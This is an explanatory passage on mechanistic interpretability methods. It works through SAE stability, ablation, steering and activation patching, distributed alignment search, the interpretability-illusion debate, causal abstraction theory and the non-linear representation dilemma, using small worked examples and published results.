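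This is compatible with the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found in large SAEs. Seventy percent of 4,000 latents is about 2,800, which is 2% of the latents in an SAE with 131,000. A small set of common features could therefore be very stable while most of a large dictionary still depends on the seed. Simulations by Song and colleagues suggest why extra latents can reduce agreement between runs. An SAE with twice as many latents as true features recovered those features well, with a similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77 because several latents could match the same feature.

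Reproducible latents also tend to affect the network's predictions more. Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of latents from the reconstructions and passed the result on to the rest of GPT-2. Removing stable latents harmed its predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. But they tested groups, so a particular stable latent may still include something the network doesn't use. For example, in the network that adds three numbers, u and w are equal on every input, so an SAE could find their combined direction with every seed, although only u affects the output.

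## Testing a direction by changing it

A probe or an SAE can find a direction that later layers don't use. An engineer can test whether a network uses a direction by changing the activation along it and seeing what happens to the output. How much she learns depends on the value she puts in.

### Ablation, steering and interchange

Consider a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. It first computes S = a + b, then stores

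u = S + c and v = S − c

in two neurons, and outputs u. Neither neuron holds S, but their average does, since (u + v)/2 = S. The direction for S therefore gives equal weight to both neurons. Half their difference, (u − v)/2, is c.

For the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3, the activation (u, v) is (6, 0) and the output is 6. An engineer can change S in three ways while leaving c at 3. *Ablation* removes the information in a direction by setting the value along it to zero or to its average over many inputs. *Steering* adds a chosen amount to the value. An *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching, replaces the value with the one from a run on another input. The input whose run is altered is the *base*, and the input that supplies the new value is the *source*. Here the source is (4, 5, 6), for which S is 9 and the activation is (15, 3).

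| Intervention on the base (1, 2, 3) | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Ablation: set S to 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Steering: add 2 to S | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Interchange of S | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Interchange of neuron u alone | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Interchange of neuron v alone | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The ablation shows that the output depends on S, at least for this input. But if S was never 0 in training, a change in the output might only mean that the network handles unfamiliar values badly. An ablation that changes nothing is ambiguous too, because normally inactive parts of a network can take over when an engineer disables another part, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

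Steering shows that someone can control the output through S. This is useful in itself, but steering can work even along a direction that the network never uses.

The interchange intervention tests the more specific claim that S is a step in the calculation. If it is, combining the source's S of 9 with the base's c of 3 should give 12, and it does. Swapping neuron u alone gives 15, the source's total, because u contains both S and c. An engineer who only checked whether ablation lowers the output could confuse S with u, since ablating either one lowers it.

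Makelov and colleagues write the swap along a direction d of length 1 as

h_new = h_base + (d · h_source − d · h_base) d.

With d = (0.71, 0.71), the readings are 12.73 for the source and 4.24 for the base. Multiplying the difference by d gives (6, 6), and adding this to the base activation changes it from (6, 0) to (12, 6). The network would produce the same activation for the input (4, 5, 3), so the swap leaves it in a state that an ordinary input can produce.

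### Learning which direction to swap

In a real network, nobody knows in advance where to look for S. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns which direction to use for S. A researcher starts with a proposed algorithm, here "compute S, then add c", and many pairs of inputs, each with a base and a source. For each pair, she calculates what the algorithm would output if S came from the source and c from the base. She then makes the swap in the network along a candidate direction and measures how far the network's output is from this prediction. Gradient descent adjusts the direction to reduce the error, without changing the network's weights.

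*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes this as learning a change of basis. DAS rotates the activation space until one of the new axes behaves like S. The rotation is an *alignment map*, a function that translates activations into the variables of the proposed algorithm. A rotation can only combine the neurons' values linearly, which limits how much of the algorithm the map itself can compute.

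A single pair of inputs is not enough to find the direction. In the addition network, swapping along (0.89, −0.45) also changes the output for (1, 2, 3) to 12 when the source is (4, 5, 6), although this direction mixes S with c. When the source is (4, 5, 3), the same swap changes the output to 8.4, but the algorithm still predicts 12. Only the equal-weight direction gives the right answer for both sources. Researchers therefore train the direction on many pairs and test it on others.

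The score is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the percentage of test pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction. Wu and colleagues say that at 100% the algorithm faithfully describes the network under the interventions tested. The algorithm is then a *causal abstraction* of the network, because interventions on one have the same effects as the matching interventions on the other. The score depends on the choice of pairs, because if S is the same in both inputs, the algorithm predicts no change and a direction with no effect will pass.

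Both groups of researchers applied DAS to the language model GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 usually continues with "Mary". A simple algorithm would determine whether the repeated name was the first or second of the two names, then choose the other one. Here the repeated name, John, came second. If the researchers swap in the value "first" from another sentence, the network should treat Mary as the repeated name and answer "John".

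Wu and colleagues looked for this variable in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its results. A single direction reached an accuracy of about 70% after layer 8 (counting from 0), compared with 11% just before it. The layer's attention heads, which move information between words, supplied most of the increase. Each head scored 0% when tested separately, so none carried the variable alone, and patching one head at a time would have missed it.

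### Three levels of causal claim

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims by Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. Suppose a probe classifies texts as positive or negative from a language model's layer-12 activations with 92% accuracy.

| Level | Claim about sentiment | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Associational | An engineer can read a text's sentiment from layer 12 | An accurate probe |
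| Interventional | Changing the direction makes the model's outputs more positive, on average, for the prompts tested | Ablation, steering or patching |
| Counterfactual | The model called this particular review positive, but would have called it negative if the direction had had a different value | The run in question, and a model of what stays the same when the value changes |

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. Successful steering doesn't show that the direction is the model's variable for sentiment, because the direction might mix several concepts or rely on a shortcut. As in the refusal example, a successful patch doesn't show that the engineer has found the only mechanism.

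Counterfactual claims require three steps. The engineer infers what else determined the output in the original run, changes the value, and recalculates the output with everything else held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching only changes the value, without justifying what to hold fixed.

This seems too strict for claims about an activation. An engineer can run the same review through the network again with the same random numbers and change one value, which a psychologist can't do with a person. Claims about sentiment itself are harder to test. To say what the model would have done if the review had been negative but otherwise the same, the engineer has to know that her change affects sentiment and not, for example, topic.

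In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% were worded at a higher level than the method supported (95% confidence interval 44–63%). Most were one level too high, typically because a paper described a patching result using terms such as "encodes" or "the circuit". About 12% were two levels too high. The rate was the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

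The language model Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and scored the claims under human oversight. Humans checked 43 of them, and 84% of those needed no correction. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then scored all the claims with a fixed prompt. Each model rated between 34% and 66% of the claims as too strong, and the models' agreement on the level of a claim's wording was below the threshold the researchers had set beforehand. The models may also share biases, because they were trained on much of the same text.

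The figure also depends on the scoring rules. The researchers scored "may encode" the same as "encodes". The figure falls to 47% if they excuse claims that were too strong only because of the word "the" or a conventional verb. Their rules also treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while the checklist they offer other researchers treats it as associational. By the checklist, a paper that trains a probe and concludes that a model "encodes" sentiment has not overclaimed. The study is reasonable evidence that causal language in the field is loose, but not a good estimate of how often papers overclaim. It also doesn't measure how many of the findings are wrong.

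### The subspace patching illusion

Even a direction that passes every interchange test may not be one the network normally uses. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that simply passes a number on to its output. If the number is S, the network has three hidden units,

h₁ = S, h₂ = 0, h₃ = S,

and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Nothing reads h₁. The unit h₂ is *dormant*, which means that it would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every input. All the information reaches the output through h₃. The table shows swaps from a source with S = 9 into a base with S = 3.

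| What the engineer swaps | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| h₁ | (9, 0, 3) | 3 |
| h₂ | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| h₃ | (3, 0, 9) | 9 |
| The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines h₁ and h₂ | (6, 3, 3) | 9 |

Swapping h₁ or h₂ alone does not change the output, but swapping along their combined direction works as well as swapping h₃. The two inputs' readings along this direction differ only because h₁ differs by 6. The swap adds 3 to h₁, which has no effect, and 3 to h₂, which the output doubles. The engineer might conclude that the network keeps S in this direction, but the swap works only by changing h₂, which is 0 for every input. No input produces the resulting activation, (6, 3, 3).

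DAS can find such directions because it only checks whether the output is right. Makelov and colleagues used it on a block of 3,072 neurons in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which earlier research had found unimportant for choosing between the two names. The block passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity can't affect anything. Many directions are therefore unread, and some of them could happen to track the position of the repeated name.

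They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average, which is the goal of the swap.

| What the researchers swapped | Block of neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

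In the block of neurons, most of the effect disappeared after removing the part of the direction that no later part of the network reads. Swapping the whole activation even strengthened the correct preference slightly. In the residual stream, all three swaps worked. Every direction there is read by some later part of the network, so "unread" was defined more loosely, as whatever the three attention heads most responsible for copying the name can't read.

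Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Swapping a single direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the unread part of the direction. They think this explains why earlier researchers could change a fact by editing a layer that didn't seem to store it. The edit may create a new path, so its success isn't evidence of where the model stored the fact.

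### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

Wu and colleagues, who include the inventors of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They object that the direction in the block of neurons had an interchange accuracy of only about 4%, which they consider a failure to find anything. They also point out that the measure in the table can exaggerate small effects. If a swap lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50%, but the model's behavior barely changes.

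This is a fair criticism of the measure, but GPT-2's preference for the correct name is usually much stronger than that. On average, it corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1. The measured 46.7% reduction in the logarithm of the odds would lower them to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a substantial effect for one of several parts of the network that contribute to the prediction.

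The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction on each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues expect many directions to pass such a test, because the algorithm only has to return the source's answer. The addition network has the same problem, since a wrong direction gives the right answer for one pair. The experiment with names doesn't have this problem, because the test sentences used new names, places and sentence patterns.

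The most fundamental disagreement is about what the small network is doing. Since 2h₂ = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂), its output can also be written as

(h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃ = S − S + S.

In this description, the network has three copies of S, two of which normally cancel out. The swap changes the first copy and gives 9 − 3 + 3 = 9. Wu and colleagues regard this as a fact about how the network represents S, and think a good method ought to discover it. Makelov and colleagues accept that both descriptions fit the small network equally well, and that rotating its hidden layer makes the suspicious direction look like the normal one.

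They have other reasons to doubt the cancellation explanation for GPT-2. They could still find such directions after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the directions don't seem to depend on anything the block learned. They also expect nearly every block of neurons between two communicating parts of a network to contain such a direction, and think it unlikely that all these blocks take part in the task but have effects that cancel out. These arguments make the dormant path more plausible but don't rule out cancellation in a particular block.

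Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the unread part of a direction is not a reliable test, because a good direction may have an unread part. Their worked example doesn't show this, because they don't rescale what is left of the direction to length 1 after removing the unread part of h₃. They find that a swap that should change the output from 1 to 5 gives only 1.8, but with the rescaling it gives 5.

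In the addition network, nothing reads neuron v, but S and c cannot be separated without it. Removing v's part of the direction leaves only neuron u, and the swap then gives 15 instead of the correct 12. Dependence on an unread neuron is therefore a reason to investigate a direction further, but not to reject it. Here the further evidence is reassuring, because a swap along the full direction produces an activation that a real input would also produce.

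### SAE latents that never fire

Researchers often judge an SAE by whether its directions match known features. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested whether latents that match well also have the right effects. Bal built a small network that compressed 32 artificial features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well, then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on its activations. These included a good SAE that kept four latents active at a time and a poor one that kept 13.

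For each of the 22 features, Bal found the latent whose decoder direction was most similar to the feature's direction. He then presented the feature alone 500 times and recorded whether the latent ever became active. He also ablated the latent, and steered with it when the feature was absent, each time comparing the effect on the feature's own output with the average effect on the other features' outputs. He called a latent *causally inert* for a feature if it never became active when the feature was present.

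In the first experiment, 17 of the 22 latents in the poor SAE (77%) were inert. Only one of those 17 passed the usual standard, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, although the paper's abstract describes the result as up to 77% of features that passed it. Bal later retrained both SAEs under stricter controls and counted only matches above the standard. This time 3 of 18 latents were inert in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one.

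These lower figures are still surprising, because the two inert matches in the good SAE had similarities above 0.999. In both cases, the network had stored two features in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned a single latent for both. The encoder sets negative readings to zero, so the latent responds to only one of the two features. A perfect match in direction is therefore weak evidence of when a latent is active.

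For these features, ablating the latent had no effect because it was already at zero. But when Bal forced one of the latents to a negative value, the missing feature's output rose 310 times as much as the other outputs on average. An engineer could use this latent to produce the feature but not to detect it. The encoder never outputs negative values, so the steering result shows the effect of the decoder's direction rather than anything the latent normally does.

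Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. He estimated each concept's direction from the prompts and lowered the required similarity to 0.5. Only seven concepts matched a latent, and one of the seven latents was inert. The problem can therefore occur in a real language model, but seven latents are too few to estimate how common it is.

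### Readable reasoning that may not matter

Some language models, called *latent reasoning models*, work through a problem without writing out their steps. Before they answer, they feed an internal activation back in as the next input several times. Researchers call each of these activations a latent thought. An engineer can record them all, so they are latent in the network sense.

Earlier researchers found readable patterns in two such models. Coconut seemed to solve puzzles about graphs by considering several branches at once and then concentrating on those that led to the target. They could also read intermediate results of arithmetic problems from CODI's latent thoughts. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) asked whether these patterns come from the feedback and whether the answers depend on them.

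Aswal and colleagues trained versions of Coconut and CODI from GPT-2 small, with six latent thoughts, and compared them with controls. One control had the same sequence of training stages as Coconut but used learned placeholders instead of activations fed back into the network. It showed the same search pattern on the graph puzzles and yielded readable arithmetic results more often than CODI. A second control kept the feedback but mixed up the order of Coconut's training stages, and its search pattern was reversed. Feedback is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the search pattern. This comparison doesn't show whether any of the models use the patterns, so the researchers also removed the latent thoughts, or the placeholders, and measured accuracy again.

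| Model | Graph puzzles, with → without | Arithmetic, with → without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
| Placeholders instead of feedback | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |
| Coconut with mixed-up training | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |

Coconut solved the graph puzzles just as well without the latent thoughts that seemed to contain its search, but its accuracy in arithmetic fell sharply without latent thoughts. The model with mixed-up training did better at arithmetic without its latent thoughts, so they must have made its answers worse.

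An unchanged score doesn't prove that the thoughts had no influence while they were present, because the model may have another way to solve the puzzle. Aswal and colleagues also used patching for this reason. They ran the model on a different problem, restored activations from the original problem, and measured how much of the original output this recovered. On the graph puzzles, restoring the latent thoughts recovered almost nothing, while restoring the activations for the question recovered a great deal. In arithmetic, restoring all the latent thoughts together was the most effective intervention for Coconut, CODI and the model with mixed-up training. These results agree well with the ablations, but the models were small and the researchers trained a separate one for each task, so the difference between the puzzles and arithmetic may not be due to the tasks alone.

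They also looked for the directions in the latent thoughts to which the models' errors were most sensitive. Removing these directions reduced accuracy in arithmetic, while removing random ones did not. On the graph puzzles, removal had little effect, but strongly amplifying the directions changed the answers of Coconut and the placeholder model more often than amplifying random ones. Aswal and colleagues conclude that a model's use of its latent thoughts is a matter of degree. The arithmetic results support this, but the amplification results are weaker evidence. Multiplying a direction by up to 100 can push an activation far outside its normal range, so a changed answer may show only that the direction could affect the output, as the dormant unit h₂ could.

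## When several interpretations pass the same intervention tests

An engineer has to decide what counts as a variable before she can intervene on one. If nothing limits her choice, she can make almost any algorithm that gives the right answers pass every interchange test. Philosophers discussed a version of this problem in 1928.

### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world behind our perceptions, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about that world. For example, someone might claim that there are three unknown things, and that an unknown relation holds between the first and the second and between the second and the third, but between no other pair. A cup, a spoon and a plate fit this claim if the relation consists of the pairs (cup, spoon) and (spoon, plate). In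 mathematics any set of pairs is a relation, so any other three objects fit it too. The claim could be false only if the number of things were wrong. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

The objection is a problem for any definition by causal role. Suppose we define life satisfaction as whatever has one relation to people's circumstances, another to their answers and a third to their health. If these can be any relations, shoe size fits the definition too. Lewis's rule that words such as "affects" keep their ordinary meaning excludes shoe size, because it does not affect anyone's answers. The rule works even better for a neural network, because an engineer can intervene to check what affects what.

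However, the choice of variables can bring back the same freedom. In the 1960s, philosophers proposed that a physical system runs a program if some mapping turns the system's successive states into the program's. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A and C. If one o'clock stands for A, two for B, three for A and four for C, then a wall clock counts as running the program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes how such "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that they needed stricter criteria. David Chalmers proposed dividing the system into parts and requiring the causal relations among the parts to match those in the program. The clock fails this test because none of its parts would have led to a different state if the program's input had been different.

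### What causal abstraction requires

Geiger and his co-authors make the idea of matching causal relations precise. Let L be a network and H an algorithm. A function τ (tau) translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and a function ω (omega) translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an abstraction of L if, for every permitted intervention i,

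τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L_i is the network after the intervention, and Run gives the values of all variables after the computation finishes. The equation requires that running the changed network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and then running the algorithm with it.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not say where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A *constructive* abstraction does, because it assigns each variable its own separate set of neurons. An example adapted from Geiger and colleagues has four inputs, each 0 or 1. The algorithm checks whether the first two are equal (B₁) and whether the last two are equal (B₂), and then outputs whether B₁ and B₂ agree. The network's first layer computes

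h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

and does the same for x₃ and x₄ with h₃ and h₄. Later layers compare h₁ + h₂ with h₃ + h₄. Since h₁ and h₂ are equal only if the first two inputs are, τ can read B₁ from this pair of neurons.

For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), B₁ is true and B₂ is false, so the output is "disagree". If the engineer replaces h₁ and h₂ with their values for (0, 1, 0, 0), B₁ becomes false and the algorithm predicts "agree". The first layer is now (0, 1, 0, 1), both sums are 1, and the network also outputs "agree".

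With an alignment map φ (phi), a variable doesn't need neurons of its own. The map turns an activation h into new coordinates (v, r), where v stands for the variable and r for everything else, and φ⁻¹ converts them back. An interchange intervention is then

h_new = φ⁻¹(v_source, r_base).

The map must be reversible, but nothing in the definition requires it to be linear.

### A dead end that becomes a cause

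Another circuit from Geiger and colleagues shows how much depends on which variables are allowed. It takes the same four inputs. Unit D₁ records whether the first two are equal, but nothing uses its value. Unit D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, and the output copies D₂. Changing D₁ therefore never changes the output.

We can also describe the circuit with two new variables. B₁ is the same as D₁, and B₂ is true if D₁ and D₂ agree. This loses no information, because B₁ and B₂ determine D₁ and D₂. For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), D₁ is true and D₂ is false, so B₁ is true and B₂ is false. If the engineer sets B₁ to false and keeps B₂ false, D₁ becomes false, and D₂ must become true because the two have to disagree. The output changes to "agree", as the two-step algorithm predicts.

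With these variables, the circuit passes every interchange test for an algorithm that compares the two pairs separately, although the circuit never does so. The new description works, with "cause" keeping its ordinary meaning, because setting B₁ now means changing D₂ too. If the engineer may only set D₁ and D₂ one at a time, the two-step algorithm fails. Restricting which variables are allowed can therefore answer Newman's objection, but the restriction has to be justified. The units are an obvious choice in a circuit diagram, but nobody knows the right units in a language model in advance.

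### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any such restriction the problem is completely general. Their theorem covers any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
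- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, some alignment map makes the algorithm pass every interchange intervention test. The algorithm must give the right final answers, because the network does, but its intermediate steps can be anything.

A small example shows how the proof works. A network receives two inputs, a and b, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Consider a late layer with two neurons whose activations are (−1, 1) for the input 00, (1, 1) for 01, (1, 2) for 10 and (−1, 2) for 11. The rest of the network outputs 1 if the first neuron is positive and 0 otherwise, so the sign of that neuron already gives the answer. But in the proposed algorithm, this layer stores V, a copy of a, and the network compares it with b afterwards.

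The map gives the four inputs the codes (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The first number stands for V and the second is the spare coordinate. Each number alone identifies the input, so a swap into the base 01 produces a mixed code whose first number identifies the source and whose second identifies the base. These two inputs determine what the algorithm would output. When the source and base differ, no input produces the mixed code, so the map can convert it into any unused activation that gives this output.

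| Source swapped into base 01 | Code after the swap | Algorithm's output | Activation the map assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 3) |
| 01 | (2, 2) | 1 | (1, 1), as before |
| 10 | (3, 2) | 0 | (−1, 3) |
| 11 | (4, 2) | 0 | (−1, 4) |

The other three bases work the same way. The algorithm passes all sixteen tests, although nothing after this layer uses a. The map contains a table of the algorithm's answers and selects activations that make the network produce them.

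The conditions are quite weak. Different inputs must produce different activations so that the codes can identify them, and every output must be reachable so that there is always a suitable activation for the map to use. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer, the usual design for language models, meets the first condition with probability 1 when its weights are random, ignoring rounding. Two inputs could share an activation only if a random weight took one exact value. The second condition can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce nearly all their possible outputs.

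The result closely resembles Newman's. If any set of pairs can be a relation, as he allowed, then only the number of things matters. Likewise, if any reversible function can be an alignment map, then the only things that matter are the network's outputs and whether it has enough distinct states.

### Maps that researchers can actually learn

The theorem proves only that a map exists. To test whether training can find one, Sutter and colleagues repeated earlier alignment searches with three kinds of map: an assignment of variables to single neurons, a rotation, and a reversible neural network, which can be highly non-linear.

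In one experiment, they trained a small network on the equality task above, with lists of four numbers in place of single digits. With rotations, the interchange accuracy for the two-step algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the network no longer kept the two comparisons separate there. With the non-linear map, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

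A further experiment is more telling because the researchers knew the right answer. The task was to decide whether

(p and q) or (q and r)

is true, where p, q and r each say whether two lists are equal. One algorithm works out the two "and" statements first. The other works out q and "p or r", and then combines them. The final answers are always the same. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use the first algorithm and others to use the second, and tested both algorithms on each. With rotations, the correct algorithm reached about 100% in the layer where the researchers had built it in, and the wrong one only about 75% or 65%. With the non-linear map, the difference almost disappeared.

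They also tested four language models from the Pythia family on sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the model has to name the recipient. The intermediate variable was again the order of the names. Only the two largest models learned the task, but the non-linear map reached 100% interchange accuracy on all four before training, when their weights were still random. This goes beyond what the theorem proves, since the theorem doesn't cover untrained models that can't solve the task. But only the two names counted as possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%, which makes the result less extreme than it sounds.

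Learning such a map is not always possible, however. For an algorithm that stores the first list of the equality task and does everything else later, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. The non-linear map could fit this algorithm with over 99% accuracy on 1,000 training examples, but not on 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues think the map lacked the capacity for the complicated function that their proof describes. Testing an algorithm with a learned map is therefore a real test, but the result depends partly on what the map can learn.

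### Many circuits in one small network

Competing interpretations can also arise without non-linear maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possibility.

They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still give all the right answers after everything else is deleted, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", so that the gates fit together and match the activations. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

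One neuron can have two readings. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0 for 00, 1 for 01 and 10, and 2 for 11. The neuron computes "or" if activations above 0.5 count as "true", but "and" if the threshold is 1.5. Both readings can work in the same circuit if other neurons supply the distinction that each reading ignores.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and searching the network for places that could hold their variables. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange accuracy, some for each algorithm. Only these 159 passed intervention tests, because the circuits were judged on outputs and activations.

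As the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

These counts probably overstate how many explanations really conflict. Suppose a network computes its answer twice and then averages the two results. Deleting either copy leaves the answer unchanged, so a search finds each copy as a separate circuit. Both descriptions are true, as long as neither copy is taken to be the only one. Small networks trained on a single task also have plenty of unused capacity. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of interpretations fell as the number of gates rose to four. But they also found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers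 of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so a more realistic task doesn't necessarily remove the problem. If two different algorithms both pass every swap, redundancy alone doesn't explain which one the network uses.

### Restricting the map

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. They can't contain a table of answers, and in the experiment with the two logical algorithms they identified the correct one. As the largest Pythia model learned to name the recipient, the linear map's accuracy also rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most complex non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start.

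The remedy assumes that the network represents the relevant variables linearly. A rotation can still find some curved representations, such as a plane in which the days of the week form a circle. But it can miss variables that are products of other quantities, such as the color of an Othello piece in the model that tracked "my" and "your" pieces. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may overlook something the network represents, and if they allow non-linear ones, they have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who use probes faced the same choice earlier and never agreed on an answer, but two of their proposals, control tasks and penalties for complex probes, could be adapted to alignment maps.

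Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that controls the output. Suppose a neuron in a language model is −3 for "The man next to the counter" and 3 for "The woman next to the counter", and no other part of the model uses it. The model continues with "is" if a second neuron is negative and "are" if it is positive. This second neuron is −1 for both sentences.

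The activations are therefore (−3, −1) for the man and (3, −1) for the woman. An engineer swaps the value along the direction that weights both neurons equally, with the woman as the source and the man as the base. This adds 3 to each neuron and gives (0, 2), so the model continues the sentence about the man with "are". Swapping the source and base gives (0, −4), and the model continues the sentence about the woman with "is". It looks as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

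In this artificial case the mistake is easy to spot, because the model outputs "is" for the woman even without an intervention. Removing the neuron that nothing else uses would also expose the mistake. In a real model, other parts may well use gender, for instance to choose between "he" and "she", so that check would be less conclusive. The mistake is also harder to notice when the algorithm predicts all the ordinary outputs correctly and is wrong only about an intermediate step. *Parasite Features* reports finding such directions in trained models, for grammatical agreement and for the addition of two-digit numbers, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Restricting the maps to linear ones removes the triviality that the theorem establishes, but a high score still doesn't show that the network uses the variable.

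### Testing on new inputs

A table of answers is useless for inputs that aren't in it, so researchers can also test whether a map works on inputs unlike those used to train it. Sutter and colleagues ran this test on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. In their main experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When the names were also new, the non-linear map failed on the model with random weights. It was still perfect on the trained model, where the linear map also did reasonably well.

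This is the best evidence that interchange tests can distinguish a network that has learned a task from one that hasn't, even with a flexible map. Geiger and colleagues also argue that the question of which maps to allow is best studied alongside generalization and prediction. They are particularly concerned about what a part of a network represents. If that depends on the part's role in an algorithm, then overly flexible maps also lead to too many claims about what the part represents.

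The test depends on which inputs count as new. In the equality task, the lists consisted of random numbers, so almost every test input was new, yet the non-linear map still exceeded 80% on random networks. The researcher has to vary whatever the map might have memorized, which was the names in the other task and something less obvious in this one.

Generalizing to new inputs also doesn't rule out a wrong description that follows a simple rule. In the circuit with the dead end, the rule "B₂ is true if D₁ and D₂ agree" works for all sixteen inputs. A map trained on some of them could easily learn this rule and then pass the tests on the rest. Success on new inputs shows that the map has found a regularity, but part of the algorithm may still be in the map rather than the network.

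### Counting equivalent interpretations as one

Some competing interpretations may differ only in wording. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two interpretations as the same if every network that implements one also implements the other. They also developed a test for whether two networks share an interpretation, which works without first finding out what that interpretation is.

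To test whether two networks share an interpretation, the method changes parts of the first network that don't matter for the task, which gives a variant with the same interpretation. It then checks whether the first network's activations are more similar to the variant's or to the second network's, measuring similarity by how well a linear function can convert one set of activations into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The score is 0 if the variant is always closer.

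To check the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, while pairs of one sorting network and one counting network averaged 0.01. Scores among the four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, so the score also reflects partial similarity. On the sentences about a recipient, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family but only 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the two use different circuits.

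This approach shortens the list of rival interpretations, but it can't replace a restriction on maps. If any reversible map is allowed, the theorem implies that every network that solves a task and meets the other conditions implements every algorithm for that task. All these algorithms would then have the same implementations and count as a single interpretation. Sun and Toneva avoid this by comparing activations linearly, so they need an assumption similar to the one researchers make when they use linear maps. Their method also requires someone to identify the parts that don't matter, which is difficult if a network contains many circuits that work equally well.

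### Usefulness or a single true explanation

Méloux and colleagues consider whether researchers need a unique explanation. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. If a swap along one direction reliably makes a model name the other person, an engineer who wants that result may not care whether the model normally uses that direction. Physicists likewise use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

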